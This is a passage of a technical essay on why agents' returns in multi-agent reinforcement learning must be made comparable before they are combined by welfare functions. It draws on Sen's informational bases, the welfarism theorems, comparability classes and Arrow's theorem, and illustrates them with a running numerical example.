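# Comparing and normalizing agents' returns before combining them into a measure of welfare

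## Returns, welfare functions and what is arbitrary in a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, and each may have its own reward function. For example, two warehouse robots may have different delivery lists, or two programs may negotiate for different companies. A designer who wants to train or judge the whole system then has several totals to consider. Designers usually combine these with a welfare function, a rule that turns the totals into one number, where higher means better for the group. The simplest rule adds the totals. Another takes the smallest total, which favours the worst-off agent.

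These rules use the totals without adjusting them, but the totals depend on numbers that a designer could have chosen differently. If a robot receives 10 points per parcel instead of 1, its best course of action stays the same, but the behaviour with the highest sum across both robots may change. This is an instance of what economists and philosophers call the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, which is whether a statement such as "A gains more than B loses" can be true or false and, if so, what makes it true.

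### Returns and joint policies

The usual formal model is the stochastic game, or Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, all the agents act at once, and the state and the actions together fix each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A joint policy, written π, consists of one policy for every agent. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, that is, in one run from a starting state to the end. Many designers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps into the episode counts for γᵗ of its face value. Chance plays a part in the environment and often in the policies, so what goes into a welfare function is an expected value:

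Jᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this quantity for two players that act on behalf of "principals", such as firms that train their systems separately before the systems interact. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead seeks one policy for many people who have different reward functions over the same states and actions. The problem of combining the returns is the same in both.

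Two agents, A and B, can follow one of three joint policies with these expected returns, A's first: x = (10, 2), y = (6, 5) and z = (1, 7). A does best under x and B does best under z. No policy is better than another for both agents, so choosing between any two means trading one agent's return against the other's.

### The welfare functions

The sum, or utilitarian welfare, is A + B. It is 12 for x, 11 for y and 8 for z, so x ranks first. A weighted sum multiplies each return by a positive weight before adding. With two agents, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so A + kB covers every case. The exchange rate k is the number of units of A's return that one unit of B's return counts for.

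Egalitarian welfare, the minimum across agents, is 2 for x, 5 for y and 1 for z, so y ranks first. Nash welfare, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the agents' gains over a reference point, the outcome that counts as zero for each of them. In bargaining theory this is the disagreement point, what each party gets if the talks fail. With the reference point at (0, 0), the products are 20 for x, 30 for y and 7 for z, so y ranks first again.

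The alpha-fair family connects the three. For positive returns, it sums Jᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) over the agents, with log Jᵢ replacing that term when α = 1. A larger α gives relatively more weight to gains for agents with low returns. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1 it ranks policies as the Nash product does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α goes to infinity, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. In the example, x ranks above y until α reaches about 0.34, after which y ranks higher.

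Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, with a single agent, maximizing the sum of returns and maximizing the minimum both reduce to maximizing that agent's own return. This is why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need to compare agents' returns or combine them into a measure of welfare.

### Changing one agent's unit

Suppose B's designer had doubled or tripled every reward but otherwise built the same system. The table shows how this affects the sum, and how adding 6 to each of B's returns affects the minimum.

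| Joint policy | A | B | A + B | A + 2B | A + 3B | min(A, B) | min(A, B + 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | **12** | 14 | 16 | 2 | **8** |
| y | 6 | 5 | 11 | **16** | 21 | **5** | 6 |
| z | 1 | 7 | 8 | 15 | **22** | 1 | 1 |

Doubling B's reward gives y the highest sum instead of x, and tripling it gives z the highest sum. Policy x beats y when 10 + 2k is more than 6 + 5k, which holds when k is below 4/3. Policy y beats z when 6 + 5k is more than 1 + 7k, which holds when k is below 5/2. So x has the highest sum for k below 4/3, y for k between 4/3 and 5/2, and z for k above 5/2. Multiplying B's reward by a factor has the same effect as multiplying k by that factor, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units of reward are fixed.

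The sum is at least immune to a shift of the zero: adding 6 to B's return under every joint policy adds 6 to every sum and leaves their order alone. The minimum has no such immunity. The shift turns x into (10, 8) and y into (6, 11), so the smaller return is now 8 under x and 6 under y, and x goes to the top. The minimum reacts to the unit as well, and in the opposite direction from the sum. Multiply B's returns by more than 3 and the largest minimum belongs to x, A's favourite; shrink them to less than a fifth and it belongs to z, B's favourite. A designer who inflates an agent's rewards thus pulls a sum toward that agent and pushes a minimum away from it. (The Nash product ignores a change of unit but depends on where the zero is.)

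Published examples are just as sensitive to the units of each player's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues study a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but differ over which one. Going to Bach together gives them (4, 1), going to Stravinsky together gives (2, 2), and splitting up gives both nothing. Bach has the larger sum and Stravinsky the larger minimum, while a fair coin that both players can see has the largest Nash product, since it gives (3, 1.5) in expectation. They worry that developers who favour different welfare functions will build systems that fail to coordinate. They locate the difficulty in asymmetric games, because in a symmetric one all impartial welfare functions accept the fair coin. But doubling the second player's payoffs, which only changes their unit, gives (4, 2) and (2, 4) for the two concerts. The game is then symmetric, so whether it poses this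 difficulty depends on the unit chosen.

Something similar happens in fairness training. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) trains a mediator, a separate agent that decides who moves first at each step, to maximize a fairness measure over the agents' expected returns. The experiments use the minimum as this measure. In the paper's introductory example, the first mover gets its preferred evening out, worth 2 to itself and 1 to the other agent. Over ten rounds, a permanent leader collects 20 and its partner 10, whereas taking turns gives each agent 15, so taking turns has the larger minimum. If the second agent's designer doubles its rewards, permanent leadership by the first agent gives 20 and 20 while taking turns gives 15 and 30, so permanent leadership now has the larger minimum.

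### Why the agents' behaviour does not settle the unit

A positive affine transformation replaces a return J with aJ + b, where a is above zero. The factor a changes the unit and b changes the zero. Neither affects how the agent should act, because a policy that maximizes J also maximizes aJ + b. An agent's best response is the policy that gives it the highest expected return when the other agents' policies are fixed, so best responses don't change either. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so the equilibria also stay the same.

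The welfare ranking lacks this stability because a sum compares returns across agents. A best response compares B's returns only with each other, so b cancels and a multiplies both sides. Going from x to y lowers A's return by 4 and raises B's by 3 before scaling by k. The sum is therefore larger at x exactly when 4 is more than 3k, an inequality neither agent has to evaluate to play well.

An observer therefore cannot learn k by watching the agents. Alamdari and colleagues note that an observer may be able to recover a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour, but every positive affine transformation of that function explains it equally well. Yet doubling one agent's reward can change which policy maximizes the sum. They conclude that aggregation methods that are unaffected by such transformations are strongly preferable. Another response is to look for the unit outside behaviour.

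Game theorists work with an even wider class of harmless changes. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) lets the added constant depend on the opponents' combination of strategies. For example, adding 10 dollars to a player's payoff in every outcome where her opponent plays his third strategy doesn't change her best responses, because she can't influence his choice. Tewolde proves that these transformations preserve best responses and equilibria in every finite game, and that no other transformation applied to each player's payoffs outcome by outcome does so.

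Such a change can turn the worst outcome for a pair of players into the best one without altering either player's best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and its sum of 2 is the lowest in the game. Adding 5 to each player's payoff whenever the other one defects doesn't change how much a player gains by defecting, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But it now gives each player 6, while mutual cooperation still gives each 3, and its sum of 12 is the highest in the game.

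*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) states that, in general, games that are equivalent in this strategic sense have the same equilibria but may differ in the payoffs at those equilibria and in the payoff that a player can guarantee itself. If b is a single constant for each agent, as "positive affine" ordinarily means, each agent's ranking of the joint policies is also preserved. This still does not settle how to compare returns between agents.

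### Where the arbitrary numbers come from

The clearest example of an arbitrary choice in a reward is its unit. A designer may reward a delivery robot per parcel or per kilogram of parcels, and if all parcels weigh the same, the two rewards differ only by a constant factor. Discounting introduces another factor. Stastny and colleagues sum the discounted rewards without rescaling them, while Alamdari and colleagues multiply the sum by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 by the first convention and 1 by the second. The choice is harmless if all agents share one discount factor. But if one agent has a γ of 0.9 and another has a γ of 0.99, the same stream of rewards gives them returns of 10 and 100 by the first convention, and 1 each by the second.

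The zero often moves because someone adds a constant c to the reward at every step. If every episode lasts exactly T steps and there is no discounting, the return rises by cT under every joint policy, which only shifts the zero. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that episode length is in general random and can depend on what the agent does. When it does, the constant can change even a single agent's best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step is changed from −1 to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

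When episodes differ in length, adding a constant to one agent's reward at each step can also change the ranking given by a sum across agents. Suppose that in the running example x and y end after 10 steps and z after 60, and that B's designer adds 0.1 to B's reward at each step. B's returns become 3, 6 and 13, and the sums become 13, 12 and 14, so z replaces x as the highest.

*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows the single-agent version of this in practice. Its system recommends a sequence of items to lead a user gradually toward a target item, and the policy decides when to stop. The average reward per step was positive under each of the three reward measures tested. Within a few hundred training steps, the sequences grew to the maximum length of ten and became nearly identical for all users. Subtracting the average reward from each step's reward removed the incentive to lengthen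 the sequence, and final performance improved.

Sometimes nobody chose the constant. Many systems learn their reward function from people who compare two short stretches of behaviour, and in the standard statistical model the preference depends on the difference between the two reward totals. Knox and colleagues show that when the stretches are equally long, adding c to every step leaves this difference unchanged, so every value of c fits the comparisons equally well. The learning procedure still produces some value of c, which is then included in the learned returns that a welfare function takes as inputs.

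The last route is reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward so that the agent learns faster. In the potential-based form, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last.

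Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, set the potential of every final state to zero, so each agent's value shifts by minus its potential at the starting state. They prove that this preserves the Nash equilibria, and that any other form of shaping can change them in some games. *ARMS* (2026), on shaping for multi-agent tasks with rare rewards, relies on the same invariance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the optimal policy can change if episodes can end in states with different potentials, because the leftover term then depends on where the agent ends up.

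Shaping that meets the condition still shifts the zero point of an agent's return. Suppose B starts six steps from its goal and its designer uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which is a natural choice. The potential at the start is −6, so B's return rises by 6 under every joint policy (last column of the table). B's designer only wanted to speed up B's learning, but the shaping also changes the joint policy with the largest minimum return from y to x.

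### Rewards and welfare

Shaping also shows why a reward need not measure how well anyone is doing. B is no better off for having received hints. A reward is primarily a training signal, and designers judge it by the behaviour it produces. A similar caution applies in game theory. Garrido-Merchán observes that the standard textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein starts from each player's preferences and treats payoffs as one way of representing them. When an agent acts for a person or firm, its reward may be a rough proxy for their interests, and comparing two agents' returns then means comparing the parties they act for. The recommender that Hou and colleagues trained earns its reward from predicted clicks and from a predicted rise in interest in the item the platform wants to promote, and neither quantity measures whether the user is glad to have seen that item.

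## Measurement scales and the comparisons they allow

Doubling B's reward changes which joint policy has the highest sum, and adding 6 to B's return changes which one has the highest minimum. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a way to classify welfare functions by whether changes like these affect their rankings. Sen was thinking of people's utilities, but his method requires only a number for each individual under each option, so it also applies to expected returns.

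### Sen's framework

Sen was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had proved in 1951 that no rule can turn every possible list of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet a few mild-looking conditions. Sen concluded that a list of rankings contains too little information, so he let the rule use numbers. Roberts (2006) examines this diagnosis in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. For returns, each agent i has a function Jᵢ that gives its expected return under every joint policy, and a profile is a list of these functions, one per agent. In the running example, the profile is the table of six numbers. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns any profile into a ranking of the joint policies.

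Some features of the six numbers depend only on how someone chose to write them down. An informational basis separates these from the features that count. It is a class of transformations. If a transformation in the class turns one profile into another, the functional must rank the joint policies the same way for both. A statement about the agents is meaningful on a given basis if no transformation in the class changes whether it is true. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) works through the classes in these terms. The table below applies the main classes to the running example, with every a above zero.

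| Class | Permitted changes | A statement that stays true | Which of sum, minimum and product keep their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(Jᵢ), a separate increasing function for each agent | A does better under x than under y | none |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢJᵢ + bᵢ | A loses less from x to y (4) than from y to z (5) | none |
| Ratio-scale, non-comparable | aᵢJᵢ | A's return under x is ten times its return under z | product |
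| Ordinal, level-comparable | φ(Jᵢ), one increasing function for all | Under y, A is better off than B | minimum |
| Cardinal, unit-comparable | aJᵢ + bᵢ | From x to y, A loses more (4) than B gains (3) | sum |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | aJᵢ + b | The gap between A and B is eight times as large under x as under y | sum, minimum |
| Ratio-scale, fully comparable | aJᵢ | Under x, A's return is five times B's | all three |

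Level comparability permits taking the square root of every return, since the same increasing function applies to both agents. The returns become about (3.16, 1.41) for x, (2.45, 2.24) for y and (1, 2.65) for z. The minimum is still highest under y, but the sums are now 4.58, 4.69 and 3.65, so y overtakes x. Someone who knows only who is better off than whom has no reason to prefer the original numbers to their square roots, and so no reason to trust either sum.

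Full comparability allows adding 20 to every return. This doesn't change the rankings by sum or by minimum, but the products become 660, 650 and 567, which puts x above y. The alpha-fair family has the same weakness. For any finite α above 0.34, y ranks first on the original numbers, but adding a large enough constant to every return puts x first. These formulas therefore need a fixed zero, as in the last row of the table. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, likewise say that the economists' version of the family, named after Anthony Atkinson, presupposes comparisons of ratios.

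If the agents share a zero but have separate units, the permitted changes are aᵢJᵢ + b. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that this class allows no more comparisons than one with no comparability. Two permitted changes show why. The first divides B's returns by 7 and then adds 1 to everyone's. The second multiplies B's returns by 7 and then subtracts 1 from everyone's. Together they leave A's returns unchanged and raise B's by 6. A functional that is unaffected by both changes is therefore also unaffected by a shift in B's zero alone. A shared zero helps only if it is fixed, as in the ratio-scale rows.

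### Welfarism

Three conditions together prevent a functional from using a different method for every profile. Unrestricted domain requires the functional to rank the options for every logically possible profile. Pareto indifference requires it to rank two options as equally good if every agent gets the same return from both. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires its ranking of two options to depend only on the agents' returns at those two options.

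Suppose that policies x and y give returns of (10, 2) and (6, 5) in one profile, and that two other policies, p and q, give (10, 2) and (6, 5) in a second profile. In a third profile, let x and p both give (10, 2), and let y and q both give (6, 5). By IIA, the functional ranks x against y in the third profile as it did in the first. Pareto indifference makes x and p equally good, and likewise y and q, so the functional ranks p against q as it ranks x against y. By IIA again, it ranks p against q the same way in the second profile. The ranking of policies therefore depends only on their returns, and a single ranking of lists of returns applies to every profile.

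This is welfarism, and Morreau and Weymark credit the theorem to Sen and Peter Hammond. If the ranking is also continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in returns cannot reverse a strict preference, a single function W(J₁, …, Jₙ) represents it, so an ordinary welfare function can replace the functional. The drawback is that W doesn't separately account for how agents obtain their returns. If A achieves its 10 under x by repeatedly blocking B's path, the blocking affects W only through B's return of 2.

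### What each class leaves standing

Suppose gains and losses are comparable across agents but levels are not. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that two more axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, then single out the unweighted sum. Strong Pareto requires that an option at least as good for every agent rank at least as high, and strictly higher if some agent does better. Anonymity requires that swapping the agents' return functions not change the ranking.

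In the running example, these axioms imply that x is better than y. Each agent's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting 2 from A's returns and 6 from B's does not change how (2, 10) compares with (6, 6). The subtraction gives (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are equally good by anonymity, so (2, 10) and (6, 6) are equally good too. Anonymity also makes (10, 2), the returns under x, as good as (2, 10). Hence x is as good as (6, 6), which strong Pareto ranks above (6, 5), the returns under y.

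Anonymity sets the exchange rate k to 1 here. Without it, Roberts explains, unit comparability leads to weighted sums, and the theorem does not specify the weights. Anonymity also does not reveal a bad choice of units. If B's designer had tripled B's rewards beforehand, the same axioms would rank z first.

Under level comparability, a rule can use only the order of the returns, not the sizes of gains and losses. In the original example, x = (10, 2) and y = (6, 5), with A's return listed first, so the order from lowest to highest is B in x, B in y, A in y, A in x. The order is the same for x = (1,000,000, 2) and y = (6, 2.001). A rule that ranks y above x in the original example must therefore do so here too, even though A loses almost a million and B gains only a thousandth. A rule that ranks x above y is just as extreme in the other direction, because it must favor a gain of a thousandth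 for A however much B loses, as long as B was already worse off.

d’Aspremont and Gevers turn this into a theorem by adding separability: agents who get the same return from every option should not influence the ranking, whatever that return is. With IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity and level comparability, two rules remain. Leximin compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on upwards. Leximax starts from the best-off agent and works downwards. Their final axiom, minimal equity, simply excludes leximax.

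Roberts describes a way to reach the minimum rule without separability. Level comparability alone leaves only rules that equate welfare with one agent's return, with the agent chosen by identity, by rank or by a mixture of the two. Anonymity rules out choosing by identity, so the rule must use a fixed rank, such as the worst-off or the median agent. An equity axiom that gives worse-off agents at least as much weight as better-off ones then narrows the choice to the minimum. With two agents, the only ranks are the lower return, which places y above x, and the higher return, which places x above y.

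The minimum and leximin differ only when the lowest returns are tied. The returns (2, 10) and (2, 3) have the same minimum, but leximin ranks the first pair higher. But leximin is discontinuous, because even a tiny increase in the second pair's lower return reverses the ranking.

Full comparability allows comparisons of both levels and differences, and the welfare function then has the form

W = m + g(J₁ − m, …, Jₙ − m)

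where m is the mean return and g is a function that doubles when all its inputs double. Adding b to every return raises m by b and leaves the deviations alone, and multiplying every return by a multiplies W by a, so neither changes the ranking. A simple choice for g is γ times the lowest deviation, with γ between 0 and 1. W is then a mixture of the mean and the minimum: 6 − 4γ for x, 5.5 − 0.5γ for y and 4 − 3γ for z. Policy x ranks first while γ is below 1/7, and y ranks first above that.

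Roberts emphasizes how much this basis excludes, although economists tend to regard it as rich. A rule on this basis cannot respond to whether everyone is destitute or thriving, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare turns one case into the other. It also cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14), it must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18).

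Mixtures of this kind can also let an agent who is unaffected by the choice of policy change the ranking. Suppose γ = 1/2 and a third agent, C, gets the same return under x and y. If C gets 20, y ranks higher, since W is about 7.7 for y and 6.3 for x. If C gets 0, C is the worst-off agent under both policies, so the ranking depends only on the mean, and x ranks higher. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require separability, which rules it out. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that, even under full comparability, the sum is the only measure for three or more agents that satisfies separability, continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) restates the result without numerical utilities.

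### A design procedure for multi-agent systems

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) proposes three steps for applying these theorems in control engineering: deciding how far the agents' costs are comparable, choosing a welfare function that this comparability permits, and using that function to optimize or evaluate the system. A designer can also start from the welfare function. One who wants to maximize a sum must first gather the information that makes gains comparable, for example through better cost models.

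Shilov and colleagues first consider irrigation. Farmers benefit from water at different rates, because crops and soils differ, and a regulator cannot verify those rates. The paper therefore assumes that benefits cannot be compared between farmers, and maximizes a product of benefits measured relative to receiving no water. If farmer i gains qᵢ per unit of water, receives xᵢ units and holds water rights cᵢ, the product multiplies together the terms (qᵢxᵢ) raised to the power cᵢ. The unknown rates only multiply the whole product by a constant, so they do not affect which allocation maximizes it. That allocation gives each farmer a share of the water proportional to its rights, a rule many water authorities already use. Maximizing a plain sum would instead give all the water to the farmer with the highest rate. The proportional result assumes that benefits are proportional to water, which is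 not true for a farmer whose crop dies below some minimum supply.

In the traffic example, the physical problem stays the same and only the basis changes. Forty long-distance commuters drive through an intermediate point, where forty short-distance commuters join them, and all eighty then choose between a fast link and a slow link.

- Under unit comparability the engineers minimize total delay, and it makes no difference who takes the fast link.
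- Under full comparability they can add a multiple of the longest individual delay. Long-distance commuters then get some compensation on the shared stretch for the delay they have already had.
- Without comparability they maximize the product of the time each commuter saves relative to uncontrolled traffic, and every commuter uses each link half the time.

Shilov and colleagues also ask what a welfare value can be used for besides ranking options. Under unit or full comparability, only ratios of differences are meaningful. The sums in the running example are 12, 11 and 8, so moving from z to y achieves three quarters of the improvement from z to x, and this stays true after any permitted change. Welfare is also 9 percent higher under x than under y, but that percentage depends on where each agent's zero is set. If B's zero moves by 6, the sums become 18, 17 and 14, and the difference falls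 to 6 percent. The same caution applies to any percentage improvement in total return that a paper on multi-agent learning reports.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, splits the procedure into four steps. The designer identifies the agents' cost functions, determines the comparability class, justifies any weights or benchmarks, and publishes the class and parameters along with the solution. The last step may be the most useful because it gives readers a specific claim to dispute, such as "equal weights, because all households have identical solar panels and face the same tariff", which a bare sum does not.

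When agents' costs are summed and the attainable costs are varied enough, a measurable proxy can replace the true costs only if it equals them up to one common factor and a separate constant for each agent. A reward that tracks each agent's interests perfectly, but on a different scale for each, does not meet this condition.

In Hall and colleagues' transport example, an operator has six buses serving a city, three serving a suburb and four spares to divide between them. A zone's utility is the total waiting time that the sp
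 buses save its travellers, which they treat as fully comparable. In simulations of a week, maximizing the sum of utilities sends more of the spares to the city, where demand is higher, while maximizing the minimum narrows the gap between the zones. When they apply the minimum to each day's realized outcome, the suburb gets more buses on the days when the city is busiest. This happens because utility counts total minutes per zone. A bus saves many minutes in a crowded city, so the suburb looks worse off and gets more buses. If utility were measured in minutes saved per traveller, the city could be the worse-off zone instead.

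The bus example also shows that it matters whether returns are averaged before or after they are combined. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a task that two agents must do twice, each time reducing the return of whichever agent does it by 10. If they take turns, each loses 10 in total. If they toss a coin each time, each still loses 10 in expectation, but half the time one agent does the task twice and loses 20, so the worse-off agent loses 15 on average. The minimum of the expected returns is therefore the same for both arrangements, but the expected minimum is higher when they take turns. For a sum, the order makes no difference.

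### Checking the theorem against its sources

The procedure is based on a theorem that Shilov and colleagues assemble from older results by Roberts and by d'Aspremont and Gevers. The theorem's families of functions are correct, but several of its conditions are too weak to imply its conclusions.

For level comparability, the theorem derives the minimum rule from IIA and weak Pareto (if every agent does better, the option ranks higher), with a footnote about a "mild equity argument". Roberts's derivation also needs anonymity. Without it, a dictatorship that ranks options only by how good they are for agent A is a counterexample, since it satisfies IIA, weak Pareto and level comparability. Minimal equity, as d'Aspremont and Gevers define it, does not exclude this dictatorship either. The same rule contradicts the claim that no functional meets the axioms under cardinal non-comparability. For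 unit comparability, the theorem requires every weight to be positive, although weak Pareto allows some to be zero. The 2026 paper corrects these errors. It lists the rank-based rules before adding equity, names dictatorship as the surviving rule under cardinal non-comparability, and allows weights of zero.

The form for full comparability needs a further restriction because W can otherwise fall when both agents do better. With γ = 3 in the mixture above, for example, W is 4 at (6, 5) but 1 at (10, 5.5). Hall and colleagues therefore require W to improve whenever any agent does.

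A subtler gap concerns ties. The claim in the 2025 version is that one continuous function reproduces the whole ranking, with continuity derived from the invariance conditions. Leximin is a counterexample, since it satisfies those conditions but no continuous function represents it. Roberts claims only that the larger weighted sum wins, and allows other information to decide ties. Hall and colleagues close the gap by making continuity a separate axiom. None of these repairs changes the recommended functions in the water or traffic examples. However, a designer who cites the theorem as proof that the minimum is the only option is also relying on anonymity and an equity axiom.

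### What an invariance condition means

Both procedures require the designer to decide which comparisons are legitimate, but neither provides a test for deciding. In the traffic example, every delay is measured in minutes, yet Shilov and colleagues offer a rationale for each of three comparability classes. Unit comparability fits if tolls put a monetary value on time. Full comparability fits if the relevant fact is that everyone has 24 hours in a day. Non-comparability fits if long-distance commuters have traded a short drive for a bigger house. They say that the choice may be political. In their 2002 chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge more generally that an observer has to select numerical functions that count as comparable before the theory can be applied, and that the theory cannot settle a dispute between observers who select different ones.

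The intermediate classes look especially hard to justify on factual grounds. d'Aspremont and Gevers remarked in 1977 that, once comparisons between individuals are allowed, full comparability is the only natural assumption. It is hard to imagine learning that A is better off than B without learning something about how much better off A is.

A second objection is that the invariance conditions don't distinguish a change in welfare from a change in the unit of measurement. Sen himself noticed in 1977 that if every number doubles, either everyone is twice as well off or someone has halved the unit, and the conditions treat both cases alike. Morreau and Weymark build an example on this remark, which can be applied to policies x and y. Suppose one unit of return stands for one delivered parcel, and the rule is to use the sum if both policies give every agent at least 2 parcels, and the minimum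 otherwise. With returns of (10, 2) under x and (6, 5) under y, the rule uses the sum and picks x.

Now suppose that demand falls and all deliveries halve, to (5, 1) and (3, 2.5). Under x, B is now below the threshold, so the rule switches to the minimum and picks y. Suppose instead that deliveries stay the same but the designer counts parcels in pairs. The numbers are again (5, 1) and (3, 2.5), but the threshold is now 1 pair, so the rule still picks x. The rule is coherent, but Sen's framework excludes it because IIA requires the same numbers to always give the same ranking.

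Morreau and Weymark address this by giving the functional a second input, the scale on which the numbers are expressed. IIA and Pareto indifference then apply only while the scale stays fixed, and invariance applies only when the numbers and the scale change together. This allows the parcel rule again, but it also greatly weakens the characterization theorems. A designer may choose any ranking that meets the other axioms for one scale, and the invariance condition only determines how that ranking translates to other scales, so unit comparability no longer leads to the sum.

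Nebel goes further and removes the numbers. A "value" in this approach is how good an outcome is for someone, just as a mass is how heavy something is, and the comparability assumption states how values relate to each other. This makes it possible to check whether an invariance condition follows from the assumption that is supposed to justify it, and Nebel argues that it never does. For example, one rule first counts the agents above some level and uses leximin only to break ties. This rule requires only comparisons of who is above whom, just as a collector can insist on rocks above a certain hardness when hardness is only a ranking. With the level at 4, the rule picks y, at (6, 5), over x, at (10, 2). If both agents really lose 3 in each outcome, y falls to (3, 2) and x to (7, −1). The rule then picks x, where one agent is still above the level, and it does so because the agents' welfare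 has changed.

Nebel's criticism of the argument for the sum is more damaging. The derivation above swapped (0, 4) for (4, 0). If levels are not comparable, it is meaningless to give A the level that B had, so the swap makes sense only for the numbers. The nearest substitute is an axiom that equal gains count equally, whoever receives them. Nebel proves that this axiom and strong Pareto imply the utilitarian ranking without any invariance condition. But someone who doubts that the sum is right will doubt this axiom for the same reasons.

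Nebel considers whether a deeper principle could restore the conditions. The principle requires that two profiles get the same ranking if they differ only by a change that preserves every relation among the values. One argument for it is that nobody could observe the difference if everyone's life were better by the same amount. Nebel replies that an undetectable difference may still be real, and that judgments about which outcomes are better might themselves be evidence about how well off people are. This leaves a mild preference for rules that satisfy the requirement, other things being equal.

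For returns, these replies work only where someone has tied the numbers to something outside the reward function, such as parcels. A hand-tuned bonus has no such tie, and neither does the constant that a learned reward model happens to settle on, so Sen's conditions apply to both in full. Even without comparability, a designer may fix a reference amount for each agent and add up changes measured in those amounts. Nebel gives a rule of this form and points out that using it requires no claim about who gains more. If the reference is five parcels for A and three for B, then in going from x to y, A loses 4/5 of its reference amount and B gains all of its own, so y ranks above x, as it does in a sum with k = 5/3. The exchange rate is then part of the rule, and the designer has to defend it as a decision about how much each agent should count.

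## Why returns without comparability carry no more than rankings

When every agent's return has its own arbitrary unit and zero, changing these units and zeros can reverse the rankings by sum, by minimum and by product. Rewards that separate designers wrote for separate purposes usually have such arbitrary units and zeros. The returns still contain more than a ranking. They show, for example, that A loses less in going from x to y than from y to z. But Sen proved in 1970 that no formula can use this extra information if it must also meet the conditions Arrow imposed on rules for combining rankings.

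### Arrow's conditions

Arrow stated his conditions for rules whose inputs are rankings, and Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, restates them for rules whose inputs are numbers. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover every possible table of expected returns. Weak Pareto requires x to rank above y if every agent gets more from x. IIA requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on the returns at x and y. Non-dictatorship requires that the ranking not follow the same agent's preferences for every table.

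A ranking here must be complete, meaning that it compares every pair, and transitive, which rules out cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists this requirement as a separate condition, which makes it easier to ask what happens without it.

Arrow held the people and the options fixed but wanted an unrestricted domain, meaning a rule that works for any preferences those people might have, because the search for a rule begins before anyone knows their tastes and values. A programmer is in the same position when choosing a welfare function for a given set of agents before their reward functions are settled. Someone who already knows that every agent wants only a larger share of a fixed resource could defend a narrower domain, as Arrow accepted.

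Non-dictatorship also concerns all tables together. In the running example, the plain sum ranks x above y above z, as A does. This doesn't make A a dictator, because tripling B's rewards reverses the sum's ranking to match B's.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of agents greater than one, no rule based on rankings alone meets all of his conditions. Sen extended this to rules based on returns, provided that applying a separate positive affine transformation to each agent's returns must not change the result.

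### The two-option argument

Consider only x and y, where A's returns are 10 and 6. Dividing them by 4 and subtracting 1.5 gives 1 and 0. Multiplying them by 250 and subtracting 1,500 gives 1,000 and 0. More generally, suppose an agent's returns at two options are p and q, with p above q, and let r and s be any other two numbers with r above s. Then the transformation with

a = (r − s) / (p − q) and b = r − ap

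turns p into r and q into s, and a is positive because both differences are. If the agent's two returns are equal, a shift turns them into any other equal pair. So A's 10 and 6 can become any two numbers in the same order.

Let J and K be two tables of returns that may differ in any way, except that each agent orders x and y the same way in both. For each agent, there is an a and a b that turn its returns at x and y in J into those in K. Applying each agent's transformation to all of its returns in J produces a third table, L.

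Without comparability, J and L must receive the same ranking. L and K contain identical returns at x and y, so by IIA they must rank x and y the same way. Hence J and K rank x and y the same way too. (Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule covers L.)

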